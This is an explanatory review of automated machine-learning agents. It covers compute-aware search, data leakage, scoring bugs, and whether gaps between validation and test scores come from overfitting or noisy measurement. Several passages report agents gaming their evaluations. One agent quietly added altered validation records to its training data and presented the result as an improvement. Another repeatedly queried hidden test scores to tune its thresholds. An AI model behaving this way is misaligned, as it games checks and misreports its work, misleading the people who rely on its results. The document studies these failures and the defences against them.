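A search that considers only scores will prefer a ten-hour script to a one-hour script if it is 0.1% more accurate. Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MARS*, changed this by including training time in the value that guides a Monte Carlo tree search. Each working candidate receives a reward

R = G × (t/L)^(−0.07)

Here t is how long the script ran and L is its time limit. G is the validation score, rescaled so that the worst candidate so far gets 0 and the best gets 1. Halving the running time raises the reward by about 5%, so speed matters mainly when candidates have similar scores.

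How similar they must be depends on the worst candidate in the search. Suppose the best retina script scores 0.92 and another scores 0.90 in half the time. If the worst script so far scored 0.50, G is 1 for the best script and 0.95 for the faster one, and their rewards are almost equal. If the worst scored 0.88, G for the faster script is only 0.5, and it would have to be about 20,000 times faster to earn the same reward as the best script. One very bad early candidate can therefore make the search favor speed over accuracy much more strongly.

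Chen and colleagues tested the penalty on the 22 Lite tasks. Performance fell both when they removed it and when they strengthened its exponent to −0.15. Under the stronger penalty, a script that uses only 1% of its time limit gets double the reward, compared with 38% more under the standard penalty, and the search increasingly favoured trivial scripts that finish quickly. With the standard penalty, 19.5% of candidates improved on the best score so far, compared with 16.1% without it. The reported uncertainties are 1.5 and 1.3 points, so the difference is suggestive but not conclusive.

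The complete MARS system did much better than older scaffolds under the same conditions. On all 75 tasks, with one A100 and 24 hours, MARS won medals in 56.0% of runs with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, compared with 37.8% for AIRA-dojo and 32.4% for AIDE. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a four-hour version of MARS won medals in 28.4% of runs and cost $9.60, while AIRA-dojo won medals in 24.4% of runs, took 24 hours and cost $39.00. Most of this lead may come from features other than the time penalty. MARS also splits its code into modules and keeps a memory of lessons from earlier candidates, and performance dropped drastically when that memory was removed.

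Pakhomov and colleagues manage compute use by having the agent write a plan before any job starts. The plan lists the jobs that the decision might need, estimates how long each will take, and identifies the least compute-intensive checks that could rule out a candidate. A program then runs these checks early, cancels jobs that are no longer needed, and calls the agent when a result requires judgement.

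In one task, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to find which methods of compressing a language model's working memory kept its scores within 2 points of the uncompressed version. After 30 minutes, one method had scored 59.96 on a short test, compared with 62.42 without compression. The agent rejected that method, and the program cancelled the method's remaining evaluations, including one that would have taken 8.1 hours. The whole run took 4.5 hours, compared with 9.7 hours for the same model without the plan.

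Across five models, the system cut the time agents took beyond a careful schedule by 82%. The reduction was about 90% for the three Claude models, but 63% for GPT-6 Astra and 48% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The team tuned the system on the same nine tasks, so it may save less time on new ones.

The program can't make up for a poor plan. One task offered 49 training runs when 24 were enough, but the program could stop early only at points the agent had written into its plan, and only 27 of 48 plans included any. On another task, the agent underestimated the length of the 8.1-hour evaluation in every plan, by a factor of 1.4 to 12 relative to its other guesses, and the program usually started that evaluation too late. A dry run could have helped. On two related tasks, trying two examples from each evaluation was enough to rank the evaluations by length, and it took 0.3% of the time. Real jobs would be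 harder to rank this way, because the simulator runs every example in an evaluation at the same speed.

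## How can a change raise the validation score and lower the test score?

Better scheduling lets an agent test more candidates, but the agent still chooses among them by validation score. That score is reliable only if the validation data relate to the training data as the test data do and the script measures performance correctly. Otherwise, a change can raise the validation score for a reason that doesn't apply to the test data. The test score may then fall because the model relies on information it won't have during testing, or because the agent discards a better candidate for one with a higher validation score.

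### Features that contain the answer

Target encoding replaces a category with the average label of its rows. Suppose a script predicts which patients will return to hospital, and one column is the postcode. Four labelled patients share a postcode. Three are in the training data, and one of those three returned. The fourth is in the validation data. The encoding is 1/3 if the script computes it from the training rows alone. If the script computes it before splitting the data, the encoding is 2/4 when the validation patient returned and 1/4 when that patient did not. The feature then contains information about the validation patient's label, and it equals the label when a postcode has only one patient.

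The postcode average for each training row also includes that row's own label, so the model learns to give the postcode far too much weight. The average cannot include the labels of test patients, so the feature loses most of its predictive value on the test set, and the model can do worse than one that never used the postcode.

*MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Spaceship Titanic, an introductory Kaggle contest. An agent built features from the column it was supposed to predict, which raised validation accuracy from 0.8188 to 0.8677 but lowered test accuracy from 0.8033 to 0.7343. This single example does not show how often agents make this mistake.

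How much a leak inflates the score depends on whether it involves labels. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared correct and faulty versions of the same pipelines on up to 2,047 tabular datasets, mostly with simple models, and measured the difference in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Target encoding with all rows inflated the AUC by 0.021 on average across 1,208 datasets with categories. Rescaling columns with statistics from all rows had no measurable effect, because those statistics contain no labels. Nam and colleagues also found a script that filled in missing ages with the median of the training and test rows combined. That breaks the same rule, but Roth's results suggest that it would barely change the score.

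A column can also reveal the answer if it was filled in after the event. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had agents predict deaths in hospital from artificial patient records. The file included the length of stay and the procedures performed, which nobody knows when a patient arrives. When the instructions said only to maximise AUC, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash each used such columns in 10 of 10 runs. When the instructions said to predict at admission, neither model used them in any of 10 runs. The agents that used these columns were therefore working towards an incomplete goal and did not break a stated rule.

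The gain from these columns can look like ordinary progress. On 430,731 real admissions, they raised the AUC by only 0.07, but they raised the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms, by 0.38. Held-out patients from the same records have the columns too, so the mistake would also raise the score on an ordinary test set. The model's performance drops when a hospital uses it on patients who have just arrived.

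### Related rows on both sides of the split

Suppose each patient in the retina task contributed one photograph of each eye. With a random five-fold split, the training data include the photograph of a validation patient's other eye about 80% of the time. The two eyes often have similar disease, so a network can get a good validation score partly by recognising the patient. This doesn't help on the test set, where all the patients are new. Switching to a larger network that memorises more might therefore raise the validation score from 0.91 to 0.94 but lower the test score from 0.86 to 0.84.

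Roth's experiments suggest that this kind of leakage favours models that memorise. He copied evaluation rows into the training data and compared six algorithms. Unlike logistic regression, decision trees with no size limit can fit every training row exactly. When the copies made up 5% of the data, the trees gained 0.011 more AUC than logistic regression, and at 30% they gained 0.064 more. Leakage can therefore change which model looks best. Two photographs of one patient are less alike than exact copies, so the effect in the retina example would probably be smaller.

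Agents can also introduce related rows themselves. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes an agent that enlarged a training set from 200 to 280 examples. Validation accuracy rose from 71.67% to 75.00%, and the agent delivered this version as an improvement. Eight of the 80 added examples were slightly altered validation records, which the agent's report did not mention. With these records in the training set, the validation score could no longer serve as evidence of improvement, though the case does not establish how much of the gain came from them. In a second run, a review step traced where the added examples came from, and the agent kept the baseline.

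### A random split when the test data come later

An agent might write a script that forecasts a shop's daily sales for the next three months from two years of past sales. If the script picks validation days at random, most of them fall between two days with known sales. The agent adds a feature that averages the sales of the day before and the day after, and the validation error drops sharply because sales change little from one day to the next.

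After the first day of the test period, neither neighbouring day has a known value. The script may fill the gap with the last known sales, which grow more out of date each day. The original version, which used the weekday and the season, would then have done better. If the agent had trained on the first 21 months and validated on the last three, the new feature would already have failed in validation.

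Roth compared random splits with splits by date on 14 datasets that have genuine timestamps. The random splits overstated the AUC by 0.023 on average, and by close to zero on datasets whose patterns did not change over time. The average is modest, but Roth used fixed models. An agent that tries dozens of changes and keeps those that raise the score could select features that exploit the random split much more heavily.

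### Tuning on the rows that give the score

In the first section's invented run, the agent tuned the cut-offs between grades on the same photographs that gave the score. Fitting ensemble weights to the validation rows causes the same problem. The score rises more when the script adjusts more values or has fewer rows. Tuning four cut-offs on hundreds of retina photographs will probably have little effect. Fitting thirty ensemble weights to 200 rows can give a large weight to a poor model that happened to do well on those rows, which makes the ensemble worse on new data.

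Choosing when to stop training is a similar adjustment. Roth found that stopping at the point that scored best on the evaluation data inflated the AUC by 0.008 on average and raised it in 76% of datasets. One safe way to build an ensemble is to fit its weights to predictions for rows that the individual models did not train on, then score the ensemble on other rows. Roth expected ensembles that use such predictions to inflate the score somewhat, but found no inflation.

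*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an extreme case. An agent running on GLM 5.2 had to detect attacks in three datasets of network traffic and could send its predictions to a scoring service. It wrote a loop that tried different thresholds, read back the accuracy on the hidden test rows, and kept the best threshold for each dataset. The log contains 128 calls to the service. One of the chosen thresholds was 0.99992, so the classification depends on tiny differences in the model's confidence that may not hold for new traffic. The reported test score also rose, because the agent had tuned the thresholds on the test rows.

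### A different split for each candidate

Many scaffolds have no fixed method for scoring their candidates. Toledo and colleagues explain in their description of AIRA-dojo that the step that writes a candidate also defines how to score it. Two scripts may therefore split the data differently, and the difference between their scores partly reflects which one got the easier validation rows.

Suppose script A has a true accuracy of 0.850 and script B 0.855, and each is scored on its own random sample of 1,000 rows. The difference in scores has a standard error of about 0.016, so A scores higher about 38% of the time. Scoring both scripts on the same 1,000 rows makes the comparison more reliable without extra training, because they get most of the same rows right and wrong. If one script is right and the other wrong on 40 of those rows, the standard error drops to 0.006 and A scores higher about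 21% of the time.

An agent can also make its validation data easier without meaning to. In the retina task, it might remove blurred photographs before splitting the data because they seem like poor training material. The validation score then rises because blurred photographs are hard to grade. The test score can fall because the test set still contains blurred photographs and the network was not trained on any.

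### A bug in the scoring code

Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe a scoring bug from the LMSYS Chatbot Arena contest, in which entrants predict whether people preferred the first of two chatbot answers, preferred the second or called it a tie. The contest uses log loss,

L = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

where n is the number of comparisons and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower is better. A perfect model scores 0, and a model that gives each outcome a probability of 1/3 scores ln 3, or about 1.10.

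The agent's script needed to convert the three outcome columns into the numbers 0, 1 and 2. A comment in the code described this conversion, but the command returned the column names, such as "winner_model_a". The scoring function, which the script had set to expect 0, 1 and 2, found no matching labels and returned a loss of 0.0 without an error message. In the paper's demonstration, arbitrary probabilities for three comparisons also score 0.0 with this error, when the correct value is 1.20.

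One candidate like this can ruin the rest of a search. Log loss cannot be lower than zero, so every correctly scored candidate ranks below the broken one. AIDE would keep extending the broken script, and each new version that inherited the scoring code would also score 0.0. The agent could no longer tell whether a change helped and would eventually submit one of these scripts.

A search that sometimes picks lower-ranked candidates would still work on other scripts, but it would spend most of its effort on the broken script and its descendants. With 14 candidates, AIRA2's selection rule would pick either the broken script or its one descendant 59% of the time. A second descendant would raise that to 75%.

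Scoring bugs can also waste a run by producing obviously wrong numbers. *ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that trains small language models and scores them in bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts text. GPT-5.1-mini got the conversion to this unit wrong, so its results ranged from zero to infinity and all 33 of its experiments were unusable. The model identified the fault in its notes, but only after it had used up its budget.

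### The best of many equal candidates

Even when the split and the scoring code are correct, the highest validation score in a search is usually too high. Suppose every candidate has a true accuracy of 0.85 and the agent measures it on 1,000 validation rows. The standard error of each score is

σ = √(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000) = 0.0113

Some candidates will score above 0.85 by luck and others below, and the agent picks the highest. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the best of 10 scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above it.

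Real candidates share much of their code and find the same rows difficult, so their errors are not independent. If the scores have a correlation of ρ, the excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). The table shows the expected best score with independent errors and with a correlation of 0.8:

| Candidates | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.8 | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
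| 10 | 0.867 | 0.858 | 0.850 |
| 100 | 0.878 | 0.863 | 0.850 |

Roth measured this effect by training the same model with different random seeds and reporting the best result. For random forests, which combine many randomised decision trees, the inflation grew from 0.012 AUC with five seeds to 0.026 with 100. For logistic regression it was zero, because every seed produced the same model.

This optimism is harmless when the candidates are equally good. The agent expects 0.878 and gets 0.85, but any other choice would also have given 0.85. Selection lowers the test score only when the candidates differ and a worse one gets the best validation score by chance.

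For example, suppose the agent's current script has a true accuracy of 0.86, and the agent tries 99 changes that each lower it to 0.85. If the scripts' errors are independent and the validation set has 1,000 rows, the current script gets the highest score only about 7% of the time. In the other 93% of cases, the agent adopts a harmful change, while its best validation score rises to about 0.88. With 10,000 rows, the current script gets the highest score about 60% of the time. More rows reduce this error because it comes from chance, but they don't remove the bias caused by a bad split or a broken scoring function.

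### Why the agent does not notice

In scaffolds like AIDE, the script that trains a model also computes its score, and the agent has no independent measurement to check it against. A human Kaggle entrant who got a disappointing score on the public leaderboard would often look for the cause, but agents on MLE-bench don't see a leaderboard score.

A misleadingly high score also leads to another improve step, whereas a crash would have led to a debug step. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) lists typical signs that the same people appear in both the training and test data: unusually high accuracy, very smooth learning curves and no confusion between classes. An agent that judges candidates mainly by their scores would probably take these as signs of a good model.

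Cross-validation does not solve the problem, because a leak usually affects all five folds, so their scores still agree. The spread between folds is also a poor guide to ordinary uncertainty. The five retina scores from the first section, with a mean of 0.91, give a conventional 95% interval of 0.896 to 0.924. Roth compared such intervals with results on large held-out sets and found that the intervals contained the held-out AUC only 55% of the time. The usual formula treats the folds as independent, although they share most of their training data. When he used the standard deviation of the folds without dividing it by the square root of the number of folds, the intervals contained the held-out AUC about 87% of the time. For the retina scores, that interval runs from 0.879 to 0.941, which is too wide to distinguish most small improvements from luck.

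### Checks a careful engineer makes

The most important precaution is to split the labelled data the same way the test data were split from them. If none of the test patients appear in the labelled data, each patient should be in only one fold. If the test data come from a later period than the labelled data, the validation data should come from a later period than the training data. An agent can often work out how the test data were split off because it has the test inputs, though not their labels. It can check whether any patient numbers occur in both the labelled and test files, and compare the date ranges.

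Other checks test the script itself or the size of a gain:

| Check | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|
| Score constant or random predictions | The result differs from the known value, such as a log loss of 1.10 for equal odds on three outcomes |
| Shuffle all the labels at the start and rerun the whole script | The validation score stays better than chance, so the features probably contain validation labels |
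| Keep each patient's rows together, or validate on later dates | The score falls sharply compared with a random split |
| Repeat the best few candidates with several seeds on the same splits | The average gain is close to zero |
| Train a classifier to tell training rows from test rows | Its AUC is well above 0.5, so the two sets differ and a random split may mislead |

The first check takes seconds and would have exposed the LMSYS bug before any training. Shuffling the labels requires a training run, though a small sample is often enough. The classifier in the last row is mainly useful for showing how the two sets differ. If it relies on the date, the engineer should consider a split by date.

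None of these checks detects every fault. Shuffling the labels will not show that a network recognises patients, because it also destroys the similarity between the labels of one patient's two eyes. It will also not detect a column recorded after the event, because the shuffled labels are no longer related to that column.

### Leakage checks built into agents

Nam and colleagues built a leakage check into their agent, MLE-STAR. Before each script runs, a language model extracts the part that prepares the data and checks whether information from the validation or test data has reached the training data. If it finds a problem, it rewrites that part and puts it back into the script. In the example with the missing ages, the corrected script computed its statistics from the training rows and applied them to the test rows.

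The check is quick because it covers only a small part of the code, so it may miss a faulty scoring function or a leak introduced during training. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on MLE-bench Lite, MLE-STAR won medals in 43.9% of runs, compared with 25.8% for AIDE with the same model. MLE-STAR also searches the web for suitable models and refines one part of the script at a time. The team did not measure the medal rate without the leakage check, so the check's contribution to the lead is unknown.

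Software that analyses code without running it can also detect leakage. *ML2B* (2025) applied such a tool to 2,520 pipelines written by language models. The tool flagged fewer than 10% of them, and roughly half of the warnings were obvious false alarms, which left about 4% of the pipelines. The tasks required separate functions for training and prediction, which makes some leaks harder to introduce, so the rate may be higher for free-form scripts. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) adds this kind of analysis to a code editor and can have a language model suggest corrections, but it is meant for human developers.

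Bao and colleagues check where each feature comes from instead of looking for suspicious code. Each original column has a label showing whether its value is known at the time of prediction. A feature computed from several columns counts as available only if all of them are, and a feature with no declared origin fails automatically. The check therefore works even when an agent combines the length of stay with other columns and calls the result a risk score. A filter based on a list of forbidden names caught the leak in 10 of 10 runs, but in none after the team disguised the column names, while the origin check still caught it every time.

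On this task, a simple program fixed the leak by removing the flagged columns and retraining the model. Sending the warnings back to a language model for repair brought no additional benefit. The method only works if someone labels the original columns correctly, and it does not catch an agent that declares a false origin for a feature.

Instructions alone were less reliable with older models. In tests from August 2026, DeepSeek V3 used a forbidden column in 9 of 10 runs despite a prompt instruction to predict at admission, and GPT-4o did so in 4 of 10. Adding a warning that a program would check for leakage reduced these counts to 5 for DeepSeek V3 and 0 for GPT-4o. When the agents received the program's findings and could revise their work, neither model's final version contained a leak in 10 runs. However, ten clean runs are compatible with a true leakage rate of up to 31%, and the logs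 from these tests are now incomplete.

Hogan and colleagues have the agents check the evaluation code before the experiments start. One agent writes the code that loads and splits the data and computes the score. Another, which has not seen the first agent's reasoning, looks for leakage, use of future information and errors in the metric. A third writes and runs tests. The team reports that 5 to 10 rounds resolved all the substantive problems, after which the reviewing agent kept raising trivial ones. They did not compare results with and without the reviewer. The team says it copied the same checked evaluation code to every run on a given task, so the failed GPT-5.1-mini run suggests that individual experiments can still get part of the scoring wrong.

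AIRA2 takes scoring away from the agent and uses hidden data, with 10% of the labelled data for the search and another 10% for the final choice. This prevents target encoding with validation labels, lucky splits and bugs in the agent's own metric. However, Hambardzumyan and colleagues divide the labelled data at random. If the test set contains new patients or covers a later period, the hidden rows will still be too similar to the training rows, and every candidate will be scored on data that doesn't represent the test set.

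## Is the gap between validation and test scores caused by overfitting or by noisy scoring?

AIRA2's hidden scoring was also an experiment. In July 2025, Toledo and colleagues found that agents' validation scores kept rising after their test scores stopped improving, and called this systematic overfitting. In March 2026, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, a team that includes many of the same people, argued that the cause was unreliable scoring.

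The two explanations call for different remedies. If a long search overfits its validation data, an agent should stop earlier or consult that data less often. If the scores are unreliable, the agent can keep searching once someone has fixed the scoring.

### How the two scores drift apart

Toledo and colleagues ran AIDE 20 times on each of the 22 Lite tasks, with one H200 GPU and 24 hours per run. Throughout each run, they took the candidate with the best validation score so far and calculated two medal rates, one using its validation score and the other using its test score. The rate based on validation scores rose throughout the 24 hours, while the rate based on test scores levelled off and then fell slightly.

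Longer runs made the difference clearer. The team repeated the experiment with ten runs per task and a limit of 90 hours, or up to 120 for some comparisons. AIDE's actual medal rate stayed flat. Tree search with the improved prompts gained until about hour 50 and then got worse. Greedy search with the same prompts peaked at about 53% and then declined too. Validation scores kept climbing, so an agent that saw only those scores would have had no reason to stop.

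### What the test scores would have been worth

To measure the cost of relying on validation scores, Toledo and colleagues compared three settings:

- **Validation scores throughout.** The agent uses them to decide which candidates to extend and which one to submit. This is normal practice.
- **Test scores for the final choice only.** The search runs as usual, and the researchers then pick the candidate with the best test score.
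- **Test scores throughout.** They guide the search as well as the final choice.

Suppose one retina candidate scores 0.93 on validation data and 0.90 on test data, and another scores 0.92 on both. Normal practice is to submit the first, because it has the higher validation score. If the researchers use test scores for the final choice, they submit the second. If a greedy agent uses test scores throughout the search, it also extends the second candidate as soon as it appears, so the rest of the search goes differently.

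Using test scores for the final choice alone produced the gain of 9 to 13 percentage points mentioned in the first section. The table shows the gain from using them throughout, and how much of that gain came from the final choice:

| Search method | Gain from test scores throughout, in points | Part recovered by the final choice alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE (greedy) | 16.6 | more than 60% |
| Greedy, improved prompts | 15.0 | more than 60% |
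| Evolutionary search, improved prompts | 12.4 | all |
| Tree search, improved prompts | 9.4 | all |

Validation scores guided evolutionary and tree search well enough, but the agents failed to pick a better candidate they had already produced. For greedy agents, misleading scores also harmed the search itself somewhat, probably because a greedy agent works only on its current top-scoring candidate, so one inflated score can misdirect many later steps.

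The missed candidate was usually close to the top of the validation ranking. When the team took the three candidates with the best validation scores and counted only the one with the best test score, the medal rate rose by about 10 points. Three candidates picked at random did worse. Validation scores therefore seem reliable for separating strong candidates from weak ones but not for ranking the strongest few, whose scores are often very close.

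No agent can obtain these gains by itself, because they depend on test labels it never receives. Even the top-three result uses those labels to pick the winner. The gains probably also overstate how good the missed candidates were, because a test set is a limited sample and the best test score among dozens of candidates is partly luck.

*Winning by Peeking* (2026), a paper on programs that search automatically for good models, makes a very similar comparison. It takes the best test score among the candidates and subtracts the test score of the candidate that validation would have picked. Toledo and colleagues interpret such a difference as performance that the agent missed, whereas *Winning by Peeking* treats it as bias from looking at the test set. The difference grew with the computing budget and reached 0.27 percentage points of accuracy at the largest budget, though few searches were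 long enough to contribute to that figure. An advantage this small can still decide a medal on a crowded leaderboard. Researchers would have to score the chosen candidate again on a third set of labelled data to find out how much of the advantage is real.

### Why the curves fit more than one explanation

Overfitting here means that the search as a whole repeatedly keeps changes that suit the particular validation rows, so its candidates improve on those rows but not on others. Noisy scoring means that the measurements are unreliable, for example because each script draws its own data split or contains a faulty scoring function. A candidate can then take the lead because of an inflated score.

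In the earlier example with 99 harmful changes, noise alone raised the validation score while the model got worse. This can happen even if the agent draws new validation rows each time. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a harmful change whose measured effect has a random error as large as the harm. For example, if a change lowers true accuracy by 0.01 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.01, the change looks like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases, its measured gain averages about 0.005.

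The paper's general formula separates these effects. With several candidates, the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain by

(1 − h²) × σ × κ + E[c]

Here σ is the spread of the measured gains, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ grows with the number of candidates. The last term, E[c], is zero when the selection data are fresh. The lower h² is, the more of the winner's lead is due to luck, and when h² is close to 0, almost all of it is. Real differences tend to be small among the last few candidates of a long search, so h² is probably low there.

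A third possible cause is that the test data differ from the validation data, for example because the test data come from a later period. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) reports that agents' own validation scores identified the better of two candidates only 72.2% of the time, compared with 61.5% for a language model that predicted the winner without running any code and 50% for guessing. The paper attributes the errors in the validation scores to overfitting and to differences between the validation and test data. We can't tell the causes apart from the 72.2% figure, because noise, overfitting and mismatched data would all lower it.

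### Taking scoring away from the agent

Toledo and colleagues prompted their agents to use consistent five-fold cross-validation, but each script still computed its own score. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected that lucky splits and false successes had caused the decline. In AIRA2, they replaced this self-scoring with what they call hidden consistent evaluation. A program splits the labelled data once, and every run on the task uses the same split. The agents train on 80% of the data. A separate process scores their candidates on a hidden 10% reserved for the search and returns only the score. The system chooses its final submission using the other hidden 10%.

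Under this procedure, AIRA2 doesn't retrain the winning candidate on all the labelled data, so the candidate misses a fifth of the examples it could have learned from.

The team compared this system with a version in which agents made their own splits and reported their own scores. Both used Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and ran on MLE-bench-30. The full system had eight H200 GPUs and three runs per task. The table gives mean percentile ranks:

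| Time | Hidden consistent evaluation | Self-reported scores | Difference between these means | Gain stated in the paper's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 | 16.5 | – |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 | 19.7 | 18.4 |

The paper's text and its results table therefore disagree by 2.0 points at 24 hours and 1.3 points at 72 hours. This may be because the medal rates for the self-reported version correspond to 101 runs and those for the full system to 90. If some tasks had extra runs, an average over runs would differ from an average over tasks. Both sets of figures show a large benefit, well above the standard errors of about 3.5 to 4.3 points on each mean.

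With self-reported scores, the agent's performance levelled off more than it declined. Hambardzumyan and colleagues write that it peaked early and then got worse, but the agent's mean percentile fell by only 0.5 points between 24 and 72 hours, far less than the standard error, and its medal rate rose slightly, from 46.5% to 47.5%. The declines in the 2025 experiment were later and clearer, but that experiment used a different scaffold, backbone model and set of tasks.

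With hidden consistent evaluation, the mean percentile rose on 24 of the 30 tasks between 24 and 72 hours. Four tasks stayed at 100. The other two, taxi-fare prediction and tweet phrase extraction, each fell by about 2 points. Choosing the final candidate by test score would have added about 4 percentile points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72.

### Testing for overfitting directly

The comparison so far shows that the new procedure works better, but not why. To look for overfitting, the team checked how AIRA2 would have performed if it had chosen its final candidate using the search data, which it had already used to score every candidate. If the search had overfitted to that data, this choice should have been clearly worse than one based on unseen data, and test performance should eventually have declined.

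| Check | Expected if the search overfits its validation rows | Expected if unreliable scoring is the main problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score every candidate on the same hidden rows | Test performance still declines in long runs | Test performance keeps improving | It kept improving for 72 hours |
| Choose the final candidate on the search rows instead of unseen rows | Clearly worse results | Similar results | The difference was marginal |

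Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that earlier work mistook inconsistent evaluation for memorisation of the data. The steady improvement is stronger evidence for this than the comparison between search rows and unseen rows, because unseen rows can only help to choose among the candidates that the search produced. If all the late candidates had descended from ones that happened to suit the search rows, choosing among them on unseen rows would not have corrected the overfitting.

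The timing of the gap also counts against gradual overfitting, which should grow as the search tests more candidates on the same data. The self-reporting version was already 16.5 points behind after three hours, and the gap was no larger after 24 hours. On heavy tasks, eight GPUs would test only about 1 to 20 candidates in those first three hours.

But the agents with hidden scoring may have led early because they tested more candidates in the same time. Five-fold cross-validation trains each model five times, whereas an agent that gets its score from outside can train once. That difference would have produced an early gap even if self-reported scores had been reliable.

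### How much of the problem is noise?

The comparison removed the fixed split, the hidden labels, the outside scoring and the separate data for the final choice all at once, so it can't show which of them mattered. A fixed split prevents differences in luck between candidates. Outside scoring prevents errors such as the LMSYS bug, which gave every model a perfect loss. Hidden labels stop an agent from building validation labels into its features.

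Only chance differences between splits are statistical noise. A leak or a broken scoring function makes the score wrong in the same direction each time, so rerunning the script with a new seed won't reveal it. Hambardzumyan and colleagues list both kinds of error, along with agents gaming their own metrics, as causes of the gap. Their results therefore better support the broad claim that bad measurement caused most of the gap than the narrower claim that random variation did.

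At 24 hours, the version with self-reported scores won gold in 30.7% of runs and the full system in 32.2%, while their mean percentiles differed by 15 points. The new procedure therefore seems to have helped mainly by preventing poor results, with little effect on the best runs. This would fit scoring bugs that ruin whole runs, but the standard errors on the gold rates are about 5 points, so there could still be a moderate difference between them.

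Researchers could separate the causes by adding the parts one at a time. For example, they could keep the agent's self-written scoring code but give every script the same folds, or they could score candidates outside the agent on a new random split each time. If the fixed folds alone recovered most of the 15 points, lucky splits would be the main cause. If outside scoring recovered most of them even with changing splits, faulty scoring code and leaks would be the more likely explanation.

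The result also comes from only one backbone model, since the team ran the self-reporting version only with Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. With Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the full system again improved between 24 and 72 hours, but the team didn't run a version without the protocol for comparison. A model that writes more reliable scoring code might gain less from outside scoring. Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more computing power.

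### Why reusing validation data may do little harm

Kaggle entrants have checked their scores repeatedly against the same data for years with surprisingly little overfitting, even though in theory a search that consults the same validation rows hundreds of times should eventually overfit them. In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final leaderboards in more than 100 Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, although individual entrants do sometimes overfit the public leaderboard.

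Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, suggest that successful training methods are usually simple enough to describe in a few words, such as a type of network, an optimiser and a learning rate. A description this short can hold little information about individual validation rows. They can test this explanation on agents.

The argument rests on counting. Any single model, fixed in advance, is unlikely to get a very misleading score on a large validation set. A search becomes risky when it can end with any of a huge number of models, because some of them will suit the validation rows by accident. If the result has to pass through a short description, the search can end with only as many models as there are descriptions. For a score between 0 and 1, such as accuracy, the validation-test gap is then at most

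√(ln(2M/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here M is the number of possible descriptions, which must be fixed before anyone looks at the validation data, and n is the number of validation rows. This assumes that the validation and test rows come from the same source. Because M appears inside a logarithm, the limit grows slowly even when M becomes enormous.

The team applied this to an agent that learns only whether each new model beats the best so far. Suppose it may test 50 models and stops after seven improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 tests in about 14 million patterns. With 5,000 validation rows and 95% confidence across all seven improvements, the allowed gap is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the last, so going from one possible pattern to 14 million only roughly doubles it.

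The limit is much looser for written descriptions. It is about 20 percentage points for a 32-token description, given a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and 5,000 rows. Bertran and colleagues point out that this calculation treats every string of tokens as equally likely, although real descriptions use a small set of familiar terms. They therefore use the number of tokens as a rough measure of complexity and rely on experiments to show how well short descriptions work.

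### Describing a solution in 32 tokens

In the main experiment, an agent running on Claude Opus in Claude Code searched for good models on eight datasets, which included census records, photographs and text. It ran for up to several hundred iterations on each dataset and saw only the validation score of each model it submitted. Training runs on GPUs lasted 5 to 10 minutes. Each time the agent reached a new best score, a second agent read its records and described the model in at most 32 or 64 tokens. A third agent then tried to build the same model from the description and the training data, without access to the earlier code or the validation data.

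With either 32 or 64 tokens, the new model came within 5% of the original validation score, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. All three failures were on image classification. When the team left the description blank on six of the datasets, the agent did only about as well as the original agent's first attempt, so the descriptions carried information.

One language-model solution had about 30 settings that differed from the defaults. Its performance held up when the team cut its description to 16 tokens but dropped sharply at 8, when details such as the batch size were lost. Sixteen tokens are enough because the agent reading them already knows a lot about machine learning, so the name of an optimiser, for example, can replace a long explanation.

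The team also reran the search, telling the agent only whether each model had improved on the best so far. On all eight datasets, these runs matched or slightly exceeded the runs with full scores when tested on data that the agent never saw. On the five classification datasets, validation accuracy and accuracy on the unseen data differed by 0.0 to 1.9 percentage points. Most useful changes were apparently large enough for the agent to recognise without an exact score.

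The explanation also predicts that gains from overfitting should disappear when a solution is reproduced from a short description. To test this, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. On several tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data. None of these 38 solutions could be reproduced from a 128-token description to within 5% of its validation score, but 58 of the other 64 could. Failure to reproduce a result identified every case of severe overfitting, with six false alarms.

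### What this means for Kaggle tasks

The results agree with those from AIRA2. In both experiments, agents received externally computed scores on fixed data whose labels they couldn't see, and the gap between validation and test scores stayed small. Neither result applies to agents that write their own scoring code, because a short description limits how much information about the validation data can reach the model but doesn't correct a wrong score.

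The compression experiment used a generous standard, however. If the original model has 94% accuracy, a new model with 89.3% is within 5% of the original and still counts as a successful reproduction. Kaggle medals often depend on far smaller differences. The experiment can rule out severe overfitting but not a loss of half a percentage point, which may be all that separates the top few candidates.

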